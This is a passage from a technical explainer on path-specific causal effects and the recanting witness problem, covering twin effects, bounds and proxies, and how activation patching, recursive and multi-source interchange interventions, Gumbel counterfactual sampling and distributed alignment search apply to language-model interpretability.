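Another option is to change the effect into one that trials can measure, as Iván Díaz proposed in 2023. His effects use a recanting twin, which is a random draw from the distribution that the witness has under a given treatment, among people with the same background characteristics. This draw replaces the person's own value along one of the two conflicting routes. It is independent of the person's own value by construction, so the joint distribution of W(0) and W(1) is no longer needed.

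*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* sets out some good properties of recanting-twin effects. They equal the natural path-specific effects, which use each person's own values, if there is no recanting witness. They are zero if the route has no effect on anyone, and they have the right sign if the route's effect goes in the same direction for everyone.

In the coin models, the twin effect of the target route compares R with a randomly drawn coin instead of the unit's own W. R matches this coin half the time whether H is 0 or 1, so the twin effect is 0 in both models. That is correct for model A, but in model B the route changes every unit's outcome. A twin effect of zero is therefore not evidence that a route affects no units, although a nonzero twin effect is evidence that it affects at least one.

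The paper tested how often the two kinds of effect disagree in simulated networks with a treatment, a witness, a mediator and an outcome, using 320 combinations of parameter values. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two kinds of effect gave different rankings of the four routes in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. For the route through both the witness and the mediator, they had opposite signs in 18.4% to 36.7% of settings. The paper's summary gives different ranges, 15% to 56% for ranking and 5% to 43% for sign. These figures don't show how common disagreement is in practice, because the parameter values do not come from any real application. In addition, the gaps behind the sign reversals were typically below 0.05 in one scenario with a binary witness and outcome.

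The two kinds of effect disagreed more often as the correlation between the witness's two counterfactual values became more negative, moving toward model B. No trial can estimate that correlation. The twin framework also includes a quantity that indicates when a recanting witness is present, but its size did not predict whether the two kinds of effect would disagree.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, handle randomness differently. They treat each edge as a channel and send the new value of the treatment along the chosen route only. They then recompute every node on the route with fresh noise, while the other edges carry their ordinary values. If the errors are independent, the resulting distribution is always identifiable, even with a recanting witness. In the coin models, the fresh noise amounts to a new toss. R copies the new coin,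 Y compares it with the old one, and the outcome is 1 half the time in both models. The same happens if the route carries the old value of H. In that case the treatment has not changed and Y would ordinarily be 0, so the new toss alone has altered the outcome.

Gong and Zhu also argue that the recanting witness criterion conflicts with the idea that more information is better, but their example overlooks a hidden common cause. Their graph has the route X→A→M→Y and an extra edge A→Y, which makes A a recanting witness for X→A→Y. If nobody measures A, they say, only X, M and Y remain, and the direct effect of X on Y is identifiable. But an unmeasured A is a hidden common cause of M and Y. Unless X alone determines A, M and Y form a recanting district, so the direct effect is not identifiable in the smaller graph either, and measuring A loses nothing.

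### Bounds, linear models and proxies

Researchers who want to keep the original effect can sometimes narrow the range of values it could take. They can't do this in the coin models, because the effect is 0 in one and 1 in the other, which are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose instead that W is 1 for 10% of units when H is 0 and for 90% when H is 1, with R and Y as before. The effect of the target route is then the proportion of units whose W changes with H. At least 80% must change to account for the difference between 10% and 90%, so the effect lies between 0.8 and 1. If we also assume that H never lowers W for any unit, the effect is exactly 0.8. If W always equals H, as in the original example network, every unit changes and the effect is exactly 1.

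*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* derives related bounds for binary outcomes on how far the natural effect can be from the twin effect. Researchers can compute these bounds from trial data. When a bound is wide, they at least know that the twin effect may be a poor substitute for the natural effect.

Linear models avoid the problem by making a stronger assumption, that the treatment raises the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background. W(1) then follows from W(0), so their joint distribution can be determined. The paper on twin effects shows that if the mediator's rule is also linear, natural and twin effects coincide and are identifiable, even when the outcome depends on the product of the witness and the mediator. Model B violates the assumption because H raises W in half the units and lowers it in the other half.

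If every rule is linear and has no interactions between variables, the effect of a route is the product of the coefficients on its edges. Psychologists have long relied on this in tests of mediation, where the standard methods assume linear relationships. Shpitser cites an estimate that about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one such test. With interactions or a yes-or-no outcome, the two most common methods no longer agree.

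Even in a fully linear system, a regression can give the wrong effect for a route. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a regression coefficient equals the effect that bypasses the other variables in the regression. In one example, the routes are X→M₁→Y and X→M₁→M₂→Y, so M₁ is a recanting witness for each. Including M₂ in the regression along with X blocks the second route but does not isolate the first. Suppose that every edge has a coefficient of 1 and that the errors of M₁ and M₂ are independent with equal variance. The effect of X→M₁→Y is then 1, but the regression coefficient on X is only 0.5. M₂ depends partly on the error in M₁, so adjusting for M₂ also removes some of the variation that X transmits to Y through M₁. If M₁ has been measured, estimating each edge of the route in a separate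 regression and multiplying the coefficients gives the correct value of 1.

Sometimes nobody has measured the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) studies how to estimate the effect of a route that bypasses it, such as H→R→Y in the example network with W hidden. The effect is edge consistent, but its formula contains W, so Wu and colleagues use two measured proxies, Z and V, instead. Given the witness and the treatment, Z must be unrelated to the mediator and the outcome. Given the witness alone, V must be unrelated to the treatment, the mediator and Z. One of their three methods works as follows within groups of people who share background characteristics.

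1. Among untreated people, find a function of V and the mediator whose average matches the average outcome at each value of Z and the mediator.
2. Among treated people, find a function of V alone whose average matches the average of the first function at each value of Z.
3. Average this second function over the untreated people.

The result is what the average outcome would be if the treatment changed only along its edge into the mediator. Subtracting the average outcome without treatment gives the effect of the route. Both functions must exist, and the proxies must vary enough with the witness. If all the variables are discrete, each proxy generally needs at least as many categories as the witness has. The method still requires the cross-world assumption, and it does not identify the effect of any single route through the witness.

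## Whether the recanting witness matters inside a neural network

Bounds, proxies and random draws all compensate for not knowing the value the witness would have had in the same individual under the other treatment. With a neural network, researchers can often obtain that value by running the network twice on the same input.

### The argument from reruns

The case for disregarding the recanting witness inside a network has three premises.

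- Researchers know every function in the network.
- With the prompt and the random seed fixed, those functions give the same result every time.
- Researchers can rerun the same prompt with the cause switched on and with it switched off.

If all three hold, W(0) and W(1) are both available for the same case, so the nested counterfactual can be calculated. In the example network, calculating the effect of the target route takes four runs.

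1. Run the network with H = 0. W is 0 and the score is 0.
2. Run it with H = 1 and save W, which is 1.
3. Run it with H = 0 again, but set W to the saved 1. Read off R, which is 2.
4. Run it with H = 0 once more, leave W at 0 and set R to 2. The score is 2.

The last run is a recursive interchange intervention, because it uses a value from a run that was itself patched. The result agrees with the definition, and no step involves estimating a probability.

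*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies how later layers of a language model compensate when researchers disable an earlier one, describes causal analysis of neural networks as almost the opposite of causal analysis in other fields. Researchers can read all of a network's values at once and chain as many interventions as they like, but the network's parts have no obvious meaning.

This is consistent with Avin and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the functions are unknown. Someone who could read the code of the two coin models would see which one turns the coin over. Pearl had already written out the effect of a route like the target route for a single unit with given functions, and noted that data do not identify the same effect even when the errors are independent.

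In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. They sort causal claims into associations, effects of interventions and counterfactuals, and hold that activation patching supports only claims about effects of interventions, such as an average change over a set of prompts. They argue that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. One of their examples is a claim about which change to the activations would have made a model refuse a harmful request, when the prompt had in fact tricked it into complying.

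For a single forward pass, a researcher can check any proposed answer by restoring the prompt, making the change and running the model. Interventions and counterfactuals differ when the second trial involves a different individual or new randomness, and rerunning the model on the same prompt involves neither. The scepticism of Joshi and colleagues applies more strongly to claims about concepts, such as harmful intent, than to claims about activations.

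### A witness at every layer

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It says that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator in a transformer. The stream feeds each component and also bypasses it, so routes through the component and routes around it start with the same segment.

This is correct as a statement about the graph if the stream is drawn as a node. We can add the stream to the example network as a node S = H, and have W and R read S instead of H, so that W = S and R = 2W + S. In the original graph, the joint effect of the routes through W has no recanting witness, because H→W and H→R are different edges. In the new graph, every route begins with H→S, so S is a recanting witness. Someone who had only the graph and population experiments could therefore identify the effect in the original graph but not in the new one.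 Yet the arithmetic is the same, and patching W in the base run gives a score of 5 in both.

Patching a whole node therefore generally fails to isolate a route, as the earlier scores of 5 and 3 from patching W and R show.

An intervention may still be able to isolate a route when a recanting witness is present. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that patching a component in a base run computes a path-specific effect, the one for the graph in which all the edges around the component are blocked. This holds because everything that bypasses the component already has its base value in a base run, so the patch changes only what the component contributes. The presence of a witness does not prevent this, but the effect covers every route through the component.

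*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail: the estimate is noisy, the explanation fits badly, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. Reporting the 5 from patching W as the effect of the target route is a failure of the last kind, because the 5 is an exact measurement of a different quantity.

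Researchers already use finer interventions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes path patching as replacing the activation of a sending component while freezing every component off the tested path at its base value. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that controlling for all interactions exactly would take a combinatorial or recursive search over mediators, which is intractable for current models. This is a serious obstacle to surveying all of a model's routes, but much less of a problem for testing a single route chosen in advance, which may need only a handful of runs.

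### Swapping prompts

Unlike H in the example network, harmful intent has no switch of its own in a language model. The model receives only text, so a change in the intent behind a request can affect it only if the text changes too. Researchers usually swap a harmful prompt for a harmless one, which also changes the topic, the vocabulary and often the length. *The Hydra Effect* treats the prompt as the fixed context in which an effect is defined, which makes the prompt the counterpart of the individual patient. On that view, swapping prompts changes the patient as well as the treatment.

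Suppose W responds to alarming words and not to intent. Let T be 1 if the prompt contains such words, let W = T, and suppose T always equals H in the researcher's prompts. The four runs above would give the same numbers as before, and an effect of 2. But a change in intent alone would leave W at 0, so the effect of intent along the target route is 0. More prompt pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for methods that learn concepts from pairs of texts, which cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the data.

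*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows how much the choice of swap can matter in a real model. It ranks the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by their importance for a task in which a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names, and should end with the other. The second prompt can either exchange the two names, which leaves a repeated name in the sentence, or use new names throughout, so that no name is repeated. A head in layer 5 that helps to detect the repetition ranks second with new names but falls outside the top 26 with exchanged names. Both rankings are valid because the two swaps are different causes, and only the new names remove the repetition.

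Researchers can partly obtain the missing quantity by writing prompts in which intent and vocabulary vary independently, such as a question about killing weeds and a harmful request in bland words. These prompts would expose the false reading of W above, but they rule out only the alternatives that researchers have thought to test.

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and change the activation along a harm direction, which lets them run the same prompt with the cause on and off. But if the direction came from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, it may include whatever else differed between them. The safest claim is about the swap itself, because researchers can compute its effect along a route exactly.

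### Sampled answers

The refusal score comes from a single forward pass, before any sampling, so the assumption of determinism holds for it. In a full answer, however, a sampler draws each token at random from the model's probabilities and feeds it back into the model, so the first word of a refusal influences everything after it and can itself be a recanting witness. Finding both of its values "in the same run" requires deciding what randomness to hold fixed.

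Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explains that at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token, the counterfactual answer is at least approximately what the model produces on the other prompt. At higher temperatures, the probabilities alone do not determine the counterfactual answer.

Suppose the first token is a refusal word half the time, whether the request is harmful or not. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the refusal word if the number is below ½. Another does the same for harmless requests but reverses the rule for harmful ones. Like the two coin models, both samplers produce the right probabilities, but with the same draw, the first always picks the same kind of token for both requests and the second never does.

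*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) resolve the ambiguity by specifying the sampler. Both use the Gumbel-max trick.

1. For every token in the vocabulary, draw an independent random number from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution.
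2. Add it to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Pick the token with the largest sum. Over many draws, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly.
4. For the counterfactual, change the prompt, recompute the probabilities and reuse the same random numbers.

The sampled token then changes only if another token's probability has risen relative to its own. If token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B has 0.4, the sampler might pick A. It will then pick A again if the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3.

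Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the method with an answer that begins "My favorite color is blue" and then mentions the sea. If a researcher changes "blue" to "purple" and replays the noise, the continuation mentions lavender, whereas ordinary resampling might produce an unrelated sentence. Replaying the noise requires storing the state of the random number generator at every step. If the researcher reuses only the random seed, the random numbers no longer line up, because the second run starts from a text with a different number of tokens.

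If nobody stored the noise, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues samples noise that could have produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a recent application, records the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to get a similar text of different quality.

Beckers objects that people who ask what a model might have written do not usually mean to hold such details fixed. If they did, and the seed came from the clock, the answer could depend on the day the model was run. He prefers to treat sampling as truly random, so that the counterfactual answer is a fresh draw for the new prompt. He also notes that Gumbel noise is only one of many samplers with the stability property above, and that these can give different answers. In one example with three tokens, the observed token becomes impossible after the change. The other two have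 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but replaying Gumbel noise selects them with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

The choice of sampler does not change a total effect averaged over many runs, because every valid sampler has the same probabilities. However, it can make the greatest possible difference to the effect of a single route. In the coin network, where R copies W and Y is 1 if the two differ, the target route's effect depends entirely on how W(1) relates to W(0).

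| How W(1) arises | Relation to W(0) | Effect of the target route |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed Gumbel noise | Always equal | 0 |
| Fresh draw | Independent | ½ |
| Sampler that reverses its rule | Always opposite | 1 |

Anyone who controls the sampler can compute all of these, and which one to report depends on the question. Replaying the noise suits questions about one particular transcript because it keeps the random draws the same. It also makes an edit's side effects visible, whereas with fresh draws two completions would often differ anyway. Ravfogel and colleagues found, in models including GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. Fresh draws better suit questions about how a model tends to behave. Researchers can avoid the choice by measuring the refusal score before sampling starts, or by supplying a fixed answer and measuring the probabilities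 the model gives it.

### Averages over prompts

Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average over many prompts, which discards the pairing between W(0) and W(1). In the coin network, W averages ½ for both values of H in both models. If we patch in ½ on the way to R, R becomes ½, which differs from both 0 and 1, so Y is always 1. The measured effect is therefore 1 in both models, although the true effect in model A is 0. W is never ½ in any run of either model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* raises the same objection to patching averages in GPT-2, arguing that the pure indirect effect is undefined because no input produces the patched activation.

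Taking the source value from a randomly chosen prompt avoids impossible values but still breaks the pairs. In the coin network, it would give ½ for both models. *The Hydra Effect* drew replacement activations from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements.

In a neural network, the missing values are easy to recover. Researchers who still have the prompts and the model can rerun each pair, compute the route's effect within that pair, and average only at the end. They should also look at the spread, because an average near zero can come from large effects in opposite directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that for 22 of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit for the names task, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across 1,000 prompt pairs was larger than the size of its average.

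### Access from outside

Everything so far assumes that researchers can access the model's internals. Someone who can use a commercial model only through a chat window or an API can swap prompts and resample answers to estimate the total effect of a swap on the text. Beckers notes that this is possible with any model, but that the most popular commercial models don't let users replay the sampling noise. An outsider also can't read or set W, so they have less information for studying a route inside the model than clinical trial investigators, who at least measure the mediator.

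The recanting witness matters in a log of internal activations just as it does for patients. Suppose a developer shares W, R and the refusal score for a million past requests, but not the model. Each request appears once, with the one value of W it produced. A further problem is that nobody assigned harmful intent at random. The developer could get the missing values by rerunning the requests. An outsider could get them by getting access to the weights, or by asking the developer to run specified patches and report the results. Running the experiment on an open model instead would give exact answers, but only about that model.

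### Features with a remainder

Knowing a model's functions exactly does not help much if W only approximates something inside it. Researchers often take their nodes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The sum rarely equals the activation, and the rest of the model may use the difference.

Suppose a learned feature F captures 80% of W in the example network, so that W = F + E, where F = 0.8H and the remainder E = 0.2H. If we send only F along the target route and keep E at its base value, R and the effect are both 1.6 instead of 2. If we also send E, we get the full effect of 2, but part of it runs through E, which has no label.

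The remainder is the activation minus the sum of the features, so researchers can compute it on every run and treat it as a separate node. Measuring the route's effect with and without that node shows how much of the effect the named features account for. Researchers cannot learn what the remainder means, or whether the features are the right ones, by rerunning the model. Joshi and colleagues point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that several different sets of features can do about equally well on both. Each set may contain a different candidate for W, and each candidate's effect can be computed exactly.

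## What interchange interventions with several sources can isolate

Researchers can get both values of a recanting witness by rerunning the model, but they still need an experiment that sends each value to the right place. Most of the patches so far took their values from a single source input. With several sources, researchers can combine values from different runs. In the example network, such combinations can isolate two of the three routes, but not the target route.

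### A test for algorithms

A multi-source interchange intervention has a base input, source inputs s₁, …, sₖ, and disjoint sets of non-input nodes X₁, …, Xₖ. Geiger and colleagues define it as a two-step procedure.

1. Run the model normally on each source input sⱼ and record the values of the nodes in Xⱼ.
2. Run the model on the base input with every set Xⱼ fixed at its recorded values, and let all other nodes compute as usual.

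The sets cannot overlap, because a node has only one value in a run. One source may be the base input, in which case the patch freezes nodes at their base values.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe *pyvene*, a software library for such experiments, and give an example with GPT-2. The base input is "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copied the layer 3 residual stream into the base run from the first source at "language" and from the second at "Italy". "Italian" was then among the five highest-scoring tokens, although none of the prompts mentions the language of Italy.

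The original purpose of these interventions was to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this, with four neurons in its first hidden layer assigned to the first pair and four to the second.

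A single-source test uses one base and one source. Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle), (triangle, square), for which the answer is False, and the source is (square, triangle), (triangle, triangle). If we give the algorithm the source's result for the first pair, it treats both pairs as unequal, so its answer becomes True. Giving the network's first four neurons their source values should change the network's answer in the same way.

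A double-source test replaces both intermediate results, each from its own source, so the algorithm's answer no longer depends on the base input. If the network's answer still does, information about the shapes must be reaching the output by a route that bypasses the eight neurons. With 3⁴ = 81 inputs, there are 81² = 6,561 single-source tests for each pair's neurons and 81³ = 531,441 double-source tests, and the hand-built network passes them all.

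Trained networks rarely do so well, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which used interchange interventions to train a network to follow a given algorithm. If the base and the sources are always the same input, the measure is simply how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

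In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) still use hierarchical equality as a benchmark. They caution that high accuracy supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not establish that the network implements the algorithm exactly. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter standard, which requires both that the network and the algorithm behave alike under interventions and that each step of the algorithm correspond to a piece of the network.

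The algorithm for hierarchical equality is a tree. Each intermediate result feeds only the final comparison, so its effect on the answer is the effect of the single route between them. In the example network, W feeds both R and Y, so the network is not a tree.

### Every such intervention on the example network

In the example network, the base input can be harmless (H = 0) or harmful (H = 1). W and R can each compute as usual, take their value from a run on the harmless request, or take it from a run on the harmful one. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 interventions, counting those that change nothing. The table gives the refusal score for each.

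| Base input | W | R as usual | R from H = 0 | R from H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | as usual | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| H = 0 | from H = 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| H = 0 | from H = 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| H = 1 | as usual | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| H = 1 | from H = 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| H = 1 | from H = 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

When W and R both come from sources, the base input does not affect Y, which confirms that H has no direct edge to Y.

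No run in the table isolates the target route. Such a run would score 2, because the base score is 0 and the route has an effect of 2, but the only scores in the table are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. To score 2, a run needs R to be 2 while Y receives W as 0. R computes 2 only when W is 1 and H is 0, and Y then also receives W as 1, which gives a score of 5. Taking R from a source doesn't help, because source runs are unpatched and R is always 0 or 3 in them. Adding more sources doesn't help either, because H has only two values.

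The other two routes do appear in the table. For H→R→Y, the model runs on the harmful request with W taken from the harmless one, so R is 1, W is 0 and the score is 1. For H→W→Y, the model runs on the harmful request with W taken from the harmful request and R frozen at its base value of 0, and the score is again 1.

One might still try to get the target route's effect by subtraction. With W held at 0, the score is 3 when R comes from the harmful run and 1 when R responds to H = 1 alone, and the difference is 2. But this is the effect of changing W→R when H→R already carries its harmful value. It matches the target route's effect only because the rules happen to be simple. Suppose the rule for the score were

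Y = R + W + R·W − (1 − W)·R·(R − 1)·(R − 3).

The extra term is zero whenever W is 1 or R is 0, 1 or 3. That covers all 18 interventions, so the table would be the same and the subtraction would still give 2. With R at 2 and W at 0, however, the score would be 4, so the true effect of the target route would be 4. Multi-source interventions on whole nodes therefore cannot determine this effect, however many times the network is rerun.

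### Taking a value from a patched run

Recursive interchange interventions can fill this gap. Geiger and colleagues define them by depth. Those at depth 0 are the interventions described above. At depth 1, a node takes the value it has in a run with a depth-0 intervention, and each greater depth builds on the previous one in the same way. The earlier four-run calculation of the target route's effect has depth 1, because it computes R with W patched and inserts the result into a run where W is not patched. With the altered rule for Y, the same calculation would correctly give 4.

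Wu and colleagues also ran their GPT-2 example in this recursive form. They copied the stream at "language" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", then copied the layer-10 stream at the last token of that patched run into "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" was again among the top five tokens. In the first version, GPT-2 combines "language" and "Italy" during the base run, whereas in the recursive version it combines them in the patched Italy run and the base run receives only the result.

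The same approach works for any single route if researchers can set every node. They start from the base run and move along the route one edge at a time. At each step, they give the next node the new value of the node before it, keep its other inputs at their base values, and record the value it computes. A route with n edges takes n runs in addition to the base run. Geiger and colleagues also write path patching as a recursive intervention.

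### Routes without shortcuts

Recursion is unnecessary if no edge connects two non-consecutive nodes of the route. Researchers can then set the start of the route to its source value, freeze every node off the route at its base value, and recompute the rest of the route. The resulting change in the output is the path-specific effect.

Each later node on the route can receive input only from the node just before it and from nodes off the route, because an edge from any node further back on the route would be a shortcut and an edge from a later one would create a loop. The inputs from off the route stay at their base values. So the node responds only to the change that arrives along the route, exactly as in the rewritten network that defines the effect.

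This is a multi-source intervention that uses the source input for the start of the route and the base input for everything off it. If the route starts at the model's input, as it does with H, one runs the model on the source input and patches the off-route nodes back to their base values. H→R→Y and H→W→Y have no shortcuts, since H has no edge to Y. The target route has two shortcuts, H→R and W→Y.

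The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we deleted W→Y from the example network, H→R would still be a shortcut, but patching W in a run on the harmless request would isolate the target route, because R would receive the new W and the old H. W→Y is the shortcut that prevents isolation in the example network, and it also makes W a recanting witness for the target route.

Another remedy is to redraw the graph. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* represents what travels along each edge as a separate quantity, called a message, and defines edge interventions as changes to messages. If there is one message from W to R and another from W to Y, we can set the first to 1 and leave the second at 0. With H = 0, R and the score are then both 2, with no recursion. Once every edge has a node for its message, no route has a shortcut. For example, the connection from W to Y now passes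 through a node off the target route, where researchers can freeze it.

In the redrawn graph, the edge interventions of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen become node interventions. In practice, this requires software that can give two components different versions of the same earlier output.

### Shortcuts in transformers

Transformers break the condition almost everywhere, because the residual stream connects each component to every later one. For example, the MLP in layer 5 affects the MLP in layer 15 at the same token position both directly and through the MLP in layer 10. If researchers patch the layer 5 MLP to isolate the route through layer 10, the change also reaches the layer 15 MLP directly, even when they freeze every component off that route.

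Token positions remove some of these shortcuts. In the "Nathan" example, an early head writes at the position of "athan", and a later head at the final "N" reads that output and affects the prediction. The logits at the final position depend directly only on the stream at that position, and the early head did not write there. The route from the early head through the later head to the logits therefore has no shortcut, and a multi-source intervention can isolate it. Extending the route back to the embedding of the first "N" introduces a shortcut, because the later head can also read that embedding directly.

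So the condition tends to hold for short routes that change position at the right moments. It fails when a signal is computed, refined and used at one position, as may well happen with a harm signal near the end of a prompt.

### Directions as nodes

Researchers can also define finer nodes. A distributed interchange intervention, in the terms of Geiger and colleagues, converts activations into new coordinates, sets some of the coordinates to their source values and converts back. Any reversible change of coordinates will do, but most work uses rotations, so that each new coordinate measures one direction in activation space. With perpendicular unit vectors φ₁, …, φₖ and a separate source activation hⱼ for each, the earlier formula for patching one direction becomes

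h + Σⱼ (φⱼ·hⱼ − φⱼ·h) φⱼ.

Different sources can now supply different parts of the same component's output.

Patching only one direction of a component's output sometimes removes a shortcut. Suppose W writes the harm signal in two perpendicular directions, and R reads only the first while Y reads only the second. Patching the first direction alone would raise R to 2 and leave the value Y reads directly from W at 0, which isolates the target route in one patched run. If R and Y read the same direction, this doesn't help, because that direction can have only one value in a run.

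Researchers seldom know the right directions in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns them. It adjusts a rotation until patching the chosen coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that inspecting the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality does not reveal whether it implements the algorithm, but that DAS can find coordinates in which it does.

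### A patch that activates a dormant direction

A search of this kind can find a direction that produces the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and show it in a network with an input x and three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, which the output ignores;
- h₂ = 0, which would affect the output but never varies;
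- h₃ = x, which carries the input to the output.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so that the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only h₁ or only h₂ doesn't change the output.

Suppose we patch along the unit vector (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source activation lies further along this direction because its h₁ is larger, and the patch spreads the difference equally over h₁ and h₂. The patched values are (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on h₂, which is normally dormant. The changed output is therefore misleading evidence that the direction carries x to the output.

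When the input changes from 1 to 5, the path-specific effect is 0 through h₁, 0 through h₂, and 4 through h₃. Patching the direction has an effect of 4, even though the direction involves only h₁ and h₂. The patch effectively adds an edge from h₁ to h₂ that the network doesn't have.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. The base and source prompts differ in which name comes first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information at the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to choose a name. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP layer between these two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream after it.

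Each patch was scored by the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that it removed. A score of 0% means the preference did not change on average, and a score above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch at layer 8, last token | Direction from DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
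| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons, but its second matrix maps them to only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions are therefore disconnected from the output, so a search has many possible illusory directions to find. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

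For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that does not affect the queries of three of the later heads, and removing it makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues explain that the stream at the last token is a bottleneck for that position, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. They conclude that patching directions in the stream is less prone to the illusion, and they do not reject the method itself.

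### The reply and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". In their view, such directions reflect how a network distributes information, and a good method should find them. They argue that a network's inputs vary in some directions that later components ignore, so even a sound direction will usually have a disconnected part.

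As an example, they apply the test to h₃ in the small network. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. By this standard even h₃ would be illusory. But the effect shrinks because the remaining vector is shorter than a unit vector. Rescaled to length one, as patching along a direction requires, it raises the output to 5 and keeps the whole effect. The same is true of the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction, which is what remains in both cases. So the test can't tell a sound direction from an illusory one in the small network, but the example doesn't show that it rejects sound ones. In GPT-2, the output of the MLP's second matrix depends on hundreds of directions, so what remains depends on the starting direction and the test is informative.

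Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), they obtained scores of about 85%. They also point out that a shift in logits can look large without changing any answer. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half its preference for that name but still chooses it.

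Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure because several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer. This seems right for studying routes, because a single route may carry only part of a signal, and a measure that counts only changed answers would miss it. Accepting the logit measure also means that the 46.7% needs an explanation, which the comparison with the whole MLP layer provides.

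In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may just return the source's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. This criticism does not apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

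What counts as a component also matters. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in their small network depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a comparable rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. That may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but a claim that a signal travels through the MLP is about the MLP alone, and it would be false here.

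The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the term "illusion" but suggests that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The MLP result is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which patching a learned direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite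 direction.

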